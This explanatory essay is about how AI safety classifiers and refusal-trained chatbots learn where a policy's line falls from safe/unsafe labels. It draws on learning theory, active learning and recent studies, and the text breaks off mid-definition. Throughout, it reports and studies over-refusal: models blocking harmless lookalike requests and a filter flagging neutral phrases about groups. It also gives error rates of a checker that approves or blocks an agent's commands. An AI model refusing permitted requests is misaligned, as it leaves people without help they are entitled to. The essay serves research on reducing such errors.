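# Learning a safety boundary from examples that sit far from it

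## What does a safe-or-unsafe verdict tell a learner?

Companies want their AI systems to decline some requests, such as one for help poisoning a neighbour, and to answer the rest. The rules that separate the two make up a policy. Developers can write a policy down, but a system has to apply it to millions of requests that the rules don't mention, so most developers rely on examples. They collect requests, replies or actions, have people or other AI models label each one safe or unsafe, and train a model until its answers match the labels. A verdict is a label like this, which marks a case as safe or unsafe without indicating how close it was.

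The boundary, or line, separates what a policy allows from what it forbids. Most collected examples lie far from it. The trained model still has to divide the cases somewhere, and where it does so (the learned line) may not be where the policy's writers intended (the policy's line).

### Where systems learn the line

A safety classifier, or guard model, is separate from the chatbot and judges whether a user's request or the chatbot's reply breaks the policy. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), trained one on 1.19 million samples. People labelled some of these; for unlabelled ones, several Qwen models voted, with a small hand-labelled set as the reference. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started from written rules instead. It listed classes of content it allows, such as recipes for mustard, and classes it forbids,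 such as recipes for mustard gas. It then had Claude write many requests and replies for every class, and used these to train one classifier for requests and one for replies. Each example's verdict comes from the class it was written to illustrate.

A chatbot can also learn to refuse by itself. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a small language model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They gave the model each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, and used a guard model to check that the reply was a refusal. They then trained the model on the accepted refusals so that it would refuse without the instruction. The training kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

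The boundary can also separate safe actions from unsafe ones. An AI agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs commands on a user's machine, and some commands delete things. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reads the user's messages and a proposed command, then approves or blocks it before it runs. The checker is a general-purpose Claude model that follows a written prompt with more than twenty default rules on what to block, so labelled examples play a smaller part. Anthropic used them to tune the checker and measure its mistakes.

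### From a score to a decision

Behind a classifier's yes or no there is usually a number. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and before it answers it computes a raw score $z$ for each word. The probability of "unsafe" is then

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

and the filter blocks the text if this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, which the operator chooses. The researchers behind *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla, set their threshold at 0.43 to balance the two kinds of error and kept a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe requests. A request with a score of 0.40 meets a refusal under the second setting and escapes one under the first, though neither the request nor the model has changed.

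Those two kinds of error are the false refusal, where the system blocks something the policy allows, and the miss, where it lets through something the policy forbids. Engineers report them as a false-positive rate (the fraction of harmless cases blocked) and a false-negative rate (the fraction of harmful cases passed). Lowering one tends to raise the other. The Claude Code checker has two stages, a quick one instructed to err on the side of blocking and a slower one that reasons about whatever the quick one flagged. In Anthropic's measurements, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced false refusals to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-refusal rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, while the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so a single action changes the miss rate by almost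 two percentage points.

An operator can adjust a guard model's threshold only if its scores are spread out. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasons before it answers gave 99.8% of cases a score of practically zero or one. When it could block no more than 1% of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

A chatbot that refuses by itself has no such setting to adjust. Its score is the probability that it will refuse, and whether it refuses in a given reply is a random draw with that probability. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the gap between intended and actual behaviour with two functions. If $H$ is the set of prompts that the policy forbids, the ideal behaviour is $T(x) = 1$ for a prompt $x$ in $H$ and $T(x) = 0$ otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The trained model's behaviour is $B_\theta(x)$,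 a refusal probability anywhere between 0 and 1, which can start to rise gradually well inside the permitted region.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, estimated such probabilities for four models by giving each of them 300 requests in three wordings. Most requests got the same response in all three wordings. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent, with mixed behaviour on 75 requests. Three tries can only give refusal rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so Gondil's finding that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% is weak evidence for the inference that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. The comparison with Gondil's own grading of the requests is more useful. The models refused requests graded "borderline" 0.3% of the time and those graded "likely harmful" 57% of the time. Their learned boundaries were about one grade further towards harm than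 the grading would suggest, though the grades are one person's reading and not any developer's policy.

### What a verdict leaves out

Take six requests about household chemicals, and a policy that allows safety information and forbids help with injuring anyone.

| Request | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. What removes limescale from a kettle? | safe |
| 2. Which cleaning products should I never mix? | safe |
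| 3. Why do bleach and ammonia-based cleaners give off a harmful vapour together? | safe |
| 4. How quickly does that vapour become dangerous in a small bathroom? | safe |
| 5. My novel's villain uses it on a lodger. How would he do it so that it works? | unsafe |
| 6. How do I gas my flatmate with cleaning products? | unsafe |

The policy's line runs between requests 4 and 5. If the training data contain only requests 1, 2 and 6, a model that refuses everything from request 3 onwards fits the verdicts perfectly, and so does a model that refuses only request 6. The first will wrongly turn away a worried parent, and the second will wrongly help anyone who mentions a novel. A test that uses the same kind of examples can't tell the two models apart. Learning theory can measure how much the learned boundary can vary within such a gap.

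The verdicts also don't record how sure the labeller was. Request 4 gets the same "safe" as the kettle request, although a second labeller might well have called it unsafe. Verdicts on replies have the same problem. *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' output, includes a reply that correctly explains that mixing bleach and ammonia-based cleaners releases chloramine vapour but leaves out the safety advice. The paper calls the reply "genuinely ambiguous", which a binary label can't record.

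Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, recorded this information and then discarded it for training. Their six annotators labelled difficult prompts on a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful, completely harmful. A prompt that asked for aiming tips in a video game came out as completely safe. Another, about becoming apprentice to a fictional poison-maker, came out as uncertain safe. The researchers then collapsed the scale to two values, and the two prompts became identical as far as a learner could know. (How reliably people can give graded labels is a separate matter.)

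The verdicts don't determine where the line between safe and unsafe falls, so other features of the data help to place it. The Qwen team found that changing the mix of examples was enough to move it. When they doubled the share of safe examples from an even balance, without changing the policy, the classifier became more permissive and moved some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe.

### Why collected examples are mostly clear cases

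Part of the explanation is how examples are labelled. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, at least three of twelve annotators labelled each conversation and the majority decided; agreement was about 74%. People agree most readily on extreme cases. When two annotators in a study by Ferrao and colleagues labelled the same prompt, they most often agreed on "completely harmful" (23.9% of all pairs) and "completely safe" (15.6%). Verdicts are less consistent near the boundary. The study took its prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing training set, and on 27.5% of them the new verdict contradicted the old one. The team had chosen prompts for which a trial classifier's predictions were uncertain, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower.

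The choice of sources widens the gap. The training set in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) combines 13,000 harmful prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) with 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a collection of factual questions, creative writing and coding tasks. A model can separate the two sets without learning where a policy's boundary lies. The harmful test prompts came from other sources, so they are a fair check on whether the model misses harmful requests. But the harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the test was unlikely to reveal a filter that wrongly refuses harmless questions about bleach. *Poly-Guard* (2025) criticises existing datasets more generally for lacking subtle harmless cases and for using harmful ones that often make the intent obvious.

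Using an AI generator does not by itself produce examples near the boundary. The Qwen team generated matched pairs to stop its classifier from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger, and its example pairs a request for making a bomb with one for making a cake. The two requests are worded alike, but the cake request is far from the policy's line. Getting closer takes deliberate effort. For each harmful category, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists related topics that must stay allowed and generates harmless prompts about them. For chemical weapons, these topics include treaties, laboratory safety, decontamination and history.

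Cleaning then removes many of the difficult cases that remain. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) had several language models judge every example and discarded any without a majority verdict. That is a sensible defence against wrong labels, but it also removes the cases on which judges split. Ferrao and colleagues discarded 11.4% of their annotations, mostly because an annotator had flagged the prompt, though the flag covered nonsense and repeats as well as ambiguity. López-Ávila and colleagues found a less visible loss. When they gave their model one attempt at each refusal, 19.88% of the harmful prompts yielded nothing usable, and the standard recipe would have dropped them. They suspect these were the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions cut the loss to 0.20%. But a person may find a prompt plainly harmful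 even if a model struggles to refuse it, so not all of that loss came from near the policy's line.

Some developers now keep the disputed cases. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotator relabel public safety data. When the new label contradicted the original, they ran the annotator three more times, and if those three runs disagreed, the example was labeled "Borderline". But the team set the proportion of such examples at only about one in twenty, and they make up 5.5% of the 811,897 training samples. The count also misses some disputed cases, because the team did not rerun the annotator on examples where its first label matched the original.

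### Three meanings of distance

"Close to the line" can refer to at least three different quantities, and a case may be near on one and far on another.

One is the margin, the distance from a case to the learned line inside the model. For a guard model with the two-word output above, the learned line lies where $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, and the margin grows with the gap between the two sides of that equation. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) projects a model's internal representations of prompts into a few dimensions and explains false refusals as errors on harmless prompts near the boundary. Such projections discard most of the dimensions, so two points that look close together in the projection may be far apart in the model. The margin is also measured from the model's line, which may differ from the policy's. Someone who writes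 "I mixed bleach and an ammonia cleaner by accident and can't stop coughing" uses many of the same words as a poisoner, and a badly trained model may place the message near its line or beyond it, though any sensible policy would place it well on the safe side.

Severity is the amount of harm that would follow. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded the severity of agents' actions from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). It used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because a user may have asked for a destructive command. A request can be clearly forbidden even when the harm is small. One of the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues list as "completely harmful" asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back.

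The remaining quantity is the share of people who would call a case unsafe. People would probably disagree about a request for a stink-bomb recipe for a school prank, though little harm could come of it. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of Polish classifiers, is trained on this share. Each text's label is the percentage of annotators who flagged it, and figures around 40–60% count as real ambiguity. But the share depends on who labels the cases and what they think the task is. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, compared five AI annotators on one safety dataset and found that every pair disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. In a dataset labelled by people, they found that some annotators had marked a chatbot's harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was offensive. Such votes lower the agreement on a case even though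 it is no closer to the policy's boundary.

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the Qwen team calls a severity level but defines by context and disagreement. The team trained two classifiers, one strict and one lenient, on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label where their predictions conflicted. A developer who reads "controversial" as "moderately harmful" may therefore be looking at a seriously harmful request on which the two classifiers disagreed.

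## How precisely can distant examples fix the line?

The simplest boundary to study is a single threshold on a scale. Suppose every request had a danger score $x$ between 0 and 1, and a policy allowed everything below some value $\theta$ and forbade everything else. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ and has only scores labeled safe or unsafe, such as 0.12 safe, 0.31 safe and 0.88 unsafe. Real requests have no such score, but with one we can calculate exactly what range of $\theta$ fits a set of labeled examples.

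### The gap between the nearest examples

Let $a$ be the highest score with a safe verdict and $b$ the lowest with an unsafe one. Every threshold above $a$ and up to $b$ reproduces all the verdicts, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. Examples further out don't narrow this range, because their verdicts follow from those at $a$ and $b$. For example, once the learner knows that 0.31 is safe, it can infer that 0.12 is safe too.

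If $n$ examples fall at random and evenly over the scale, the nearest one below $\theta$ is on average about $1/(n+1)$ away, and so is the nearest one above. The average width of the gap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[b-a] \approx \frac{2}{n+1}$$

as long as $\theta$ isn't very close to either end. With 100 examples that is about 0.02, and with 1,000 about 0.002. Ten times the precision costs ten times the labels.

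A learner that can choose its questions needs far fewer labels. It asks about 0.5, finds out which half contains the line, asks about the middle of that half, and so on. If $\theta$ is 0.70, it asks about 0.5 (safe), 0.75 (unsafe), 0.625 (safe), 0.6875 (safe), 0.719 (unsafe), 0.703 (unsafe) and 0.695 (safe). After these seven answers the gap is 1/128 of the scale, or about 0.008. Random examples would need about 255 labels to do as well on average. This is the standard illustration of active learning, in which the learner picks the cases that people label. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) also uses it to show that the number of labels needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with random examples, but grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the learner chooses them.

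Both calculations assume that examples can turn up anywhere on the scale. Most collected safety data consist of clear cases, so suppose instead that no example lies within a distance $m$ of the line. Then $a \le \theta - m$ and $b \ge \theta + m$, and so

$$b - a \ge 2m$$

however many examples the developer adds. If $m$ is 0.1, a million labels leave at least a fifth of the scale undecided. Nine labels spread at random over the whole scale would do about as well.

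The usual guarantees of learning theory don't rule this out, because they define error as the chance of misclassifying a new example from the same source as the training data. If that source never produces a case in the gap, every threshold in the gap has zero error and satisfies the guarantee. The choice of threshold matters only when users send requests that fall in the gap.

### Where training puts the line

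A trained model has some definite threshold, so something other than the verdicts must have selected it. One candidate is the maximum-margin rule, which puts the line as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. On a scale this is the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. With several features, the line consists of the points where $w \cdot x + c = 0$, with one weight in $w$ for each feature and a constant $c$, called the intercept. Write $y_i = 1$ for an unsafe example and $y_i = -1$ for a safe one. The rule is then

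$$\min_{w,\,c} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i (w \cdot x_i + c) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

The nearest example lies at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from the line, so the smallest weights that meet the conditions give the widest margin.

Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, follow this rule by design. Modern models learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions don't match the labels. The loss has no explicit term for the margin. Yet Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a straight line can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the usual losses tends towards the maximum-margin line.

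An example on the correct side adds roughly $e^{-u}$ to the loss, where $u$ grows with both its distance from the line and the size of the weights. The total never quite reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights. At first, a near example with $u = 5$ might contribute about 150 times as much as a distant one with $u = 10$. When the weights have doubled, the values are 10 and 20, and the near example contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples on each side noticeably affect the line's direction, and they keep the line midway between them.

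Midway can be the wrong place. Suppose that the policy's line is at 0.70, the safe examples reach up to 0.40 and the unsafe ones start at 0.75. The learned line settles at 0.575. The model classifies every training example correctly, and it wrongly blocks everything from 0.575 to 0.70, an eighth of the whole scale. If the nearest safe example is $m_s$ below the policy's line and the nearest unsafe one is $m_u$ above it, the learned line falls at

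$$\theta + \frac{m_u - m_s}{2}.$$

The direction of the error therefore depends on which side's examples are farther from the true boundary. Bland safe examples put the line too low, so the system refuses safe requests, and blatant unsafe examples put it too high, so the system allows harmful ones. Adding a thousand more safe examples below 0.40 would leave the line at 0.575, but adding a single one at 0.65 would move it to 0.70.

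The formula also shows that distant examples can fix the line exactly if they are equally far from it. A safe example at 0.45 and an unsafe one at 0.95 give exactly 0.70. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) also notes that, with any number of features, two examples are enough to teach a boundary that cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. But only someone who already knows where the boundary is can pick such a pair.

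Actual training also stops well short of the limit. Soudry and colleagues showed that the gap between the line's direction and its final direction shrinks at a rate of about $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes roughly the square of the number of steps so far, for example a million instead of a thousand. Before the limit, the starting weights and the numbers of examples on each side still influence the line. That may be why the Qwen team could make its classifier more permissive by doubling the share of safe examples, whereas extra clear cases would have made no difference at the limit.

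The weights, meanwhile, grow in proportion to $\log t$, so the scores become more extreme. In the worked case, a harmless request at 0.65 would get an "unsafe" probability of about 0.95 after a thousand steps and 0.997 after a million, if we ignore a correction term that grows more slowly. No labelled example lies within 0.10 of that request, so the score reflects how long the model trained and is weak evidence about the policy. Soudry and colleagues saw the same growth when they trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and the end, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on those images more than doubled because it gave increasingly extreme scores to the images it still misclassified.

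The theorem covers lines through the origin. Treating the intercept $c$ as one more weight extends it to other lines, but gradient descent then minimises $\|w\|^2 + c^2$, which can give a slightly different line. In the worked case, it still gives 0.575.

### Two features that usually go together

With two features, distant examples can leave unclear both where the line falls and which features it depends on. Suppose one feature is dangerous wording and the other is harmful intent, each running from 0 to 1, and the policy forbids harmful intent regardless of wording. The training data contain an innocent question in innocent words at (0,0), labeled safe, and an openly violent request at (1,1), labeled unsafe.

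The maximum-margin line, where wording and intent add up to 1, passes through (1,0) and (0,1). A photographer who asks how to shoot a bride against the light is at (1,0), with alarming words and no bad intent. A burglar who politely asks how to find out when a neighbour is away is at (0,1). The learned line leaves both cases unclassified. A line that depends only on wording or only on intent would fit the examples at (0,0) and (1,1) equally well, and more examples at those two points can't show which line is right.

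Now add the photographer's question with a safe verdict. The conditions for the two examples with dangerous wording are

$$w_{\text{wording}} + w_{\text{intent}} + c \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{wording}} + c \le -1.$$

Subtracting one inequality from the other gives $w_{\text{intent}} \ge 2$. The smallest weights that satisfy all three examples are 0 for wording and 2 for intent, with $c = -1$, which moves the line to intent = 1/2. The photographer gets an answer and the burglar doesn't, although nobody labelled a request like the burglar's.

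The tie in the two-example version depends on both features having the same scale. Inside a model, differences in wording might be larger than differences in intent. If wording runs from 0 to 2, the two original examples put the line where twice the wording plus the intent equals 2.5. Although both examples are labeled correctly, this line wrongly blocks the photographer, who is now at (2,0) and scores 4, and wrongly helps the burglar, who scores 1. Adding the photographer's question as an example keeps the line at intent = 1/2, however much the wording scale is stretched.

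The added example works because it differs from the violent request only in intent. Suppose the violent request also had a third feature, such as an angry tone. A safe example with dangerous wording but a calm tone would remove the weight on wording but leave tone and intent tied, as wording and intent were before. To isolate intent, the safe example needs both the dangerous wording and the angry tone, but no harmful intent.

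### How much of this applies to large networks

The result that training leads to the midpoint assumes a straight line in fixed features, examples that such a line can separate, plain gradient descent and unlimited training. A guard model built from a language model meets few of these conditions. Its features change during training, and developers usually fine-tune it only briefly.

Researchers have extended parts of the theory to deep networks. In homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by some number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, gradient descent tends towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A point can satisfy these conditions without maximizing the margin, just as the slope can be zero at a saddle as well as at the top of a hill. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro,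 2021) constructs data on which a simple two-layer network, trained from a random start, has a real chance of ending at a point where small changes to its weights would still improve the margin.

Language models aren't homogeneous, partly because they have residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to many networks with such connections. Its theorem applies once training has made the loss very small, and the further the network is from being homogeneous, the smaller the loss has to be.

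Developers also train most large models with methods other than plain gradient descent, commonly Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, or the newer Muon, which works on whole matrices of weights. Soudry and colleagues had already found that Adam reached a different line from gradient descent after they multiplied one feature of a small dataset by 20. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) explain this difference by showing that each method favours a maximum margin relative to its own measure of the size of the weights. Adam's measure is the largest single weight, and Muon's is the most that any of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. Two developers with identical labelled data could therefore get different lines because they chose different optimisers. The proof covers smooth homogeneous networks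 and assumes that the direction of the weights converges, so it too does not extend to a working language model.

These theorems also use "margin" in a less literal sense. They describe how large a network's weights must be to separate the examples, which needn't correspond to a distance between requests in any of its layers. The figure of 0.575 is therefore an illustration and can't predict where a particular guard model's boundary will fall. The argument about the gap still holds, because it makes no assumption about the training method. A large network can represent more boundaries than a model limited to straight cuts, so more of them usually fit the same verdicts.

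Wrong labels also make the line harder to place. They are more common near it, and a model with more weights than examples can fit even the wrong labels perfectly. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues studied this problem in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), using a linear model whose labels contain random noise. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. Training to the maximum-margin limit leaves an error in the probabilities that more data don't remove. For a broad class of such problems, a model that fits every label also needs exponentially many examples to classify well, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The theorem supports stopping early, but its stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so it doesn't provide a usable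 rule for when to stop.

### What better-chosen examples can do

If the trouble is the gap, the obvious remedy is to ask about cases inside it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, gave this idea a general form. For a set of labelled examples $S$, they defined the region of uncertainty as

$$R(S) = \{x : c_1(x) \neq c_2(x) \text{ for some } c_1, c_2 \text{ that fit all of } S\},$$

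where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are boundaries that the learner could adopt. On the scale from 0 to 1, the region is the gap. A random example teaches the learner something only if it falls inside, so with a gap of 0.02, about 98 of the next 100 random labels would be wasted. Their method draws unlabelled cases, discards those outside the region and asks for labels on the rest.

A neural network has too many possible boundaries to compare them all, so the researchers approximated the region with two networks. Both fit the labelled examples, but one marked as few other cases positive as possible and the other marked as many as possible. The researchers then got labels for cases where the two networks disagreed.

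They also tried a simpler version with one network, asking about cases whose score lay between 0.1 and 0.9. This could fail badly. In one run, the task was to learn a shape made of two separate triangles, and the initial random examples had missed one of them. The network confidently classified that whole area as negative, so none of the next ten rounds of questions covered it. Cohn and colleagues observed that networks tend to become "overly confident" in regions where they have no data. The request at 0.65 has the same problem.

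The gains from the two-network method varied with the task. On an artificial problem with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially, halving about every 32 examples until it reached 1.5%. In a more practical test, networks had to judge whether an electrical grid was operating safely or risked overload. Networks trained on 500 random cases and 2,000 chosen ones were wrong on 4.21% of test cases, compared with 4.82% for networks trained on 2,500 random cases. This improvement was far smaller than halving the gap with every question would suggest.

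People, too, learn a boundary faster when they choose the examples. Castro, Kalish and colleagues (2008), in *Human Active Learning*, told 33 students that spiky alien eggs hatch into snakes and smooth ones into birds, and asked them to find the shape at which one changes to the other. Some students saw random eggs, while others chose which egg to hatch next. When the hatching results were always right, the students who chose made better guesses throughout the session, and their error shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts.

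But the error shrank slowly, halving about every 22 questions, when the theoretical bound allows halving every two. Students had trouble telling apart eggs closer than about 0.06 on the scale, and perfect bisection reaches that width after four questions, so eyesight may explain part of the slow progress. Wrong answers reduced the advantage of choosing eggs, and when 40% of the answers were wrong, the students who chose did no better than those who saw random eggs. Six more students watched a computer choose the eggs and did well even when many answers were wrong. Most of them had noticed that the computer's choices were closing in on the boundary and copied the latest one, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether these students had learned the boundary.

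People who supply examples to a learner don't naturally start near the line either. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked people to teach a robot a threshold on a scale. Teaching theory recommends two examples close to the threshold, one on each side. The participants followed three strategies, one of which was to start with easy cases and move to harder ones. According to *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of slides that discusses the experiment, no participant started at the boundary. If people who write training examples for a policy behave similarly and stop early, they will leave a wide gap around the line.

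With more than one feature, even the best choice of questions may not reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, considered $m$ unlabelled points on a circle that a straight line may cut anywhere. If the line cuts off a sliver containing a single point, that point is unsafe and all the others are safe. A "safe" answer about any other point rules out only the sliver around that point. To tell this case from one in which every point is safe, the learner may have to ask about all $m$ points, as many as it would need without choosing. (Asking which of two points is closer to the line can reduce the number of labels needed in such cases.) But if every possible cut is equally likely, the average number of questions is only about $\log m$, because most cuts leave many points on both sides.

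A year later, Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* showed how the number of labels needed depends on the line. The learner first labels random points until it has found one on each side, then narrows down the two places where the line crosses the circle. The first step takes about $1/i$ labels, where $i$ is the share of points on the smaller side, and the second takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For a policy that forbids one request in a thousand, that means roughly a thousand labels to find the first unsafe case and perhaps a few dozen more to locate the line. Collections of deliberately harmful prompts shorten the search for kinds of harm that developers have thought of, but not for a narrow kind that nobody thought to include.

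Learning a boundary takes more labels when there are many features, but choosing which examples to label still helps. For boundaries through the origin and suitably regular data in $d$ dimensions, *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) shows that the minimum number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $d/\varepsilon$ for random examples and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for chosen ones. With 1,000 dimensions and a target error of 1%, that is 100,000 labels versus about 4,600, ignoring constants. The savings may not extend to complex networks. Cohn and colleagues warned that when a network has many inputs or hidden units, the region of uncertainty can cover nearly everything until the network has already learned the boundary well, and choosing examples helps little after that.

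All these bounds assume that some available boundary fits every label. If labels conflict or the model can't represent the policy exactly, no boundary does, and older analyses guaranteed savings only in restricted cases. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that choosing well which examples to label always reduces the main term in the number of labels needed, compared with labeling random examples. The term is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available boundary. If that boundary gets 2% of cases wrong, the term is about a fiftieth of its size for random examples, up to a constant. The saving shrinks as the best boundary gets worse, so it is smallest for policies that a model can follow only roughly.

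## Why do correctly labelled examples still produce false refusals?

In 2022, OpenAI's content filter scored the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, suggest this imbalance as a possible cause. The labels were correct. One of the safe examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail, and OpenAI's policy explicitly allowed neutral statements about a group. But a model that treats the phrase as a sign of hate gets 17 of the 21 examples right. Some of the hateful examples also misspelled the words that made them hateful ("klll", "D3ath"), so the phrase was an easier clue.

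A feature that predicts the labels without being what the policy is about is a shortcut, like dangerous wording in the earlier two-feature example.

### Shortcuts in words and replies

Markov and colleagues looked for shortcuts by deleting pieces of a training example until the filter's score dropped below 0.8. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the filter mostly relied on the right words. One exception was the full stop, which contributed to the score. Manual testing also showed that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many hateful examples came from collections of tweets. Deletion shows which words a score depends on but not why, so the 17-to-4 explanation remains a plausible guess.

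Kim and Kim (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Refuse without Refusal*, because they changed the training data and measured the effect. They trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, varying only the wording of the refusals. In the standard version, each refusal began with a stock apology and then gave a reason. Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in a test called XSTest. When trained on refusals without the apology, it answered 71%. Removing the apology made the model only slightly less safe. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another.

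The apology's meaning explains little of this. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. With fifteen different apologies in rotation, it answered 55%. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to link refusal to a few surface features of the request.

Kim and Kim then added the apology only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of 50 harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for a model trained without apologies. For "kill", the rate fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions. Compliance on questions containing "money" fell whichever word was chosen, but it fell most when that word was "money". The experiment is causal evidence that a model can learn a shortcut based on a single word, but the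 size of the effect is uncertain.

A model can also learn shortcuts from the innocent parts of a harmful request, such as the request for help creating a video when someone wants a video of fake testimonials. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned ones. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, with four times the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% with loose paraphrases of the cleaned requests, which dropped some of the original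 details.

### How refusal spreads during training

All requests pass through the same weights, so a training step that makes a model refuse one request also changes its responses to others. How much they change depends on the examples' gradients. An example's gradient lists how much its loss would change with each weight, and a training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. A step that lowers the loss on one example therefore also lowers it on examples with similar gradients.

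*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked refusals in three models as they trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily rose to about 10%. A gradient-based measure of similarity between harmful requests and lookalikes was high and stayed nearly constant, so ordinary training did little to separate the two. These correlations are consistent with similarity causing refusals to spread to lookalikes, but they don't establish it.

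The training data in that experiment contained no set of lookalikes with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why false refusals persist even when the training data includes such a set. They first looked inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model with 32 layers. Each layer turns the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In two-dimensional plots of these points, harmful requests and lookalikes form distinguishable groups at layer 13 and overlap more in deeper layers.

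Such plots discard most of the dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the full lists of numbers, using 200 requests of each kind. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random lookalike, so guessing gives 0.5. The score rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29. The separation therefore does shrink in the later layers, but it doesn't disappear. It is less clear whether this causes false refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses many lookalikes, and its late layers prepare the next word of the reply. The two groups may converge there because the model is about to refuse both.

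Chen and colleagues computed one gradient for each of 200 harmful requests paired with a refusal. The ten directions that best captured these gradients accounted for 78% of their total squared length. For ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, the figure was 29%. To test whether the difference arose because refusals resemble one another, the researchers also paired the ordinary requests with the same 200 refusals, which gave 57%. The similarity of the refusals therefore explains part of the concentration, and the rest comes from pairing them with harmful requests.

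Because harmful examples push the weights in much the same directions, their effects add up. To see what this does to a lookalike $x$, let $y$ be its correct, helpful answer and $y'$ a refusal. Chen and colleagues define the refusal preference margin as

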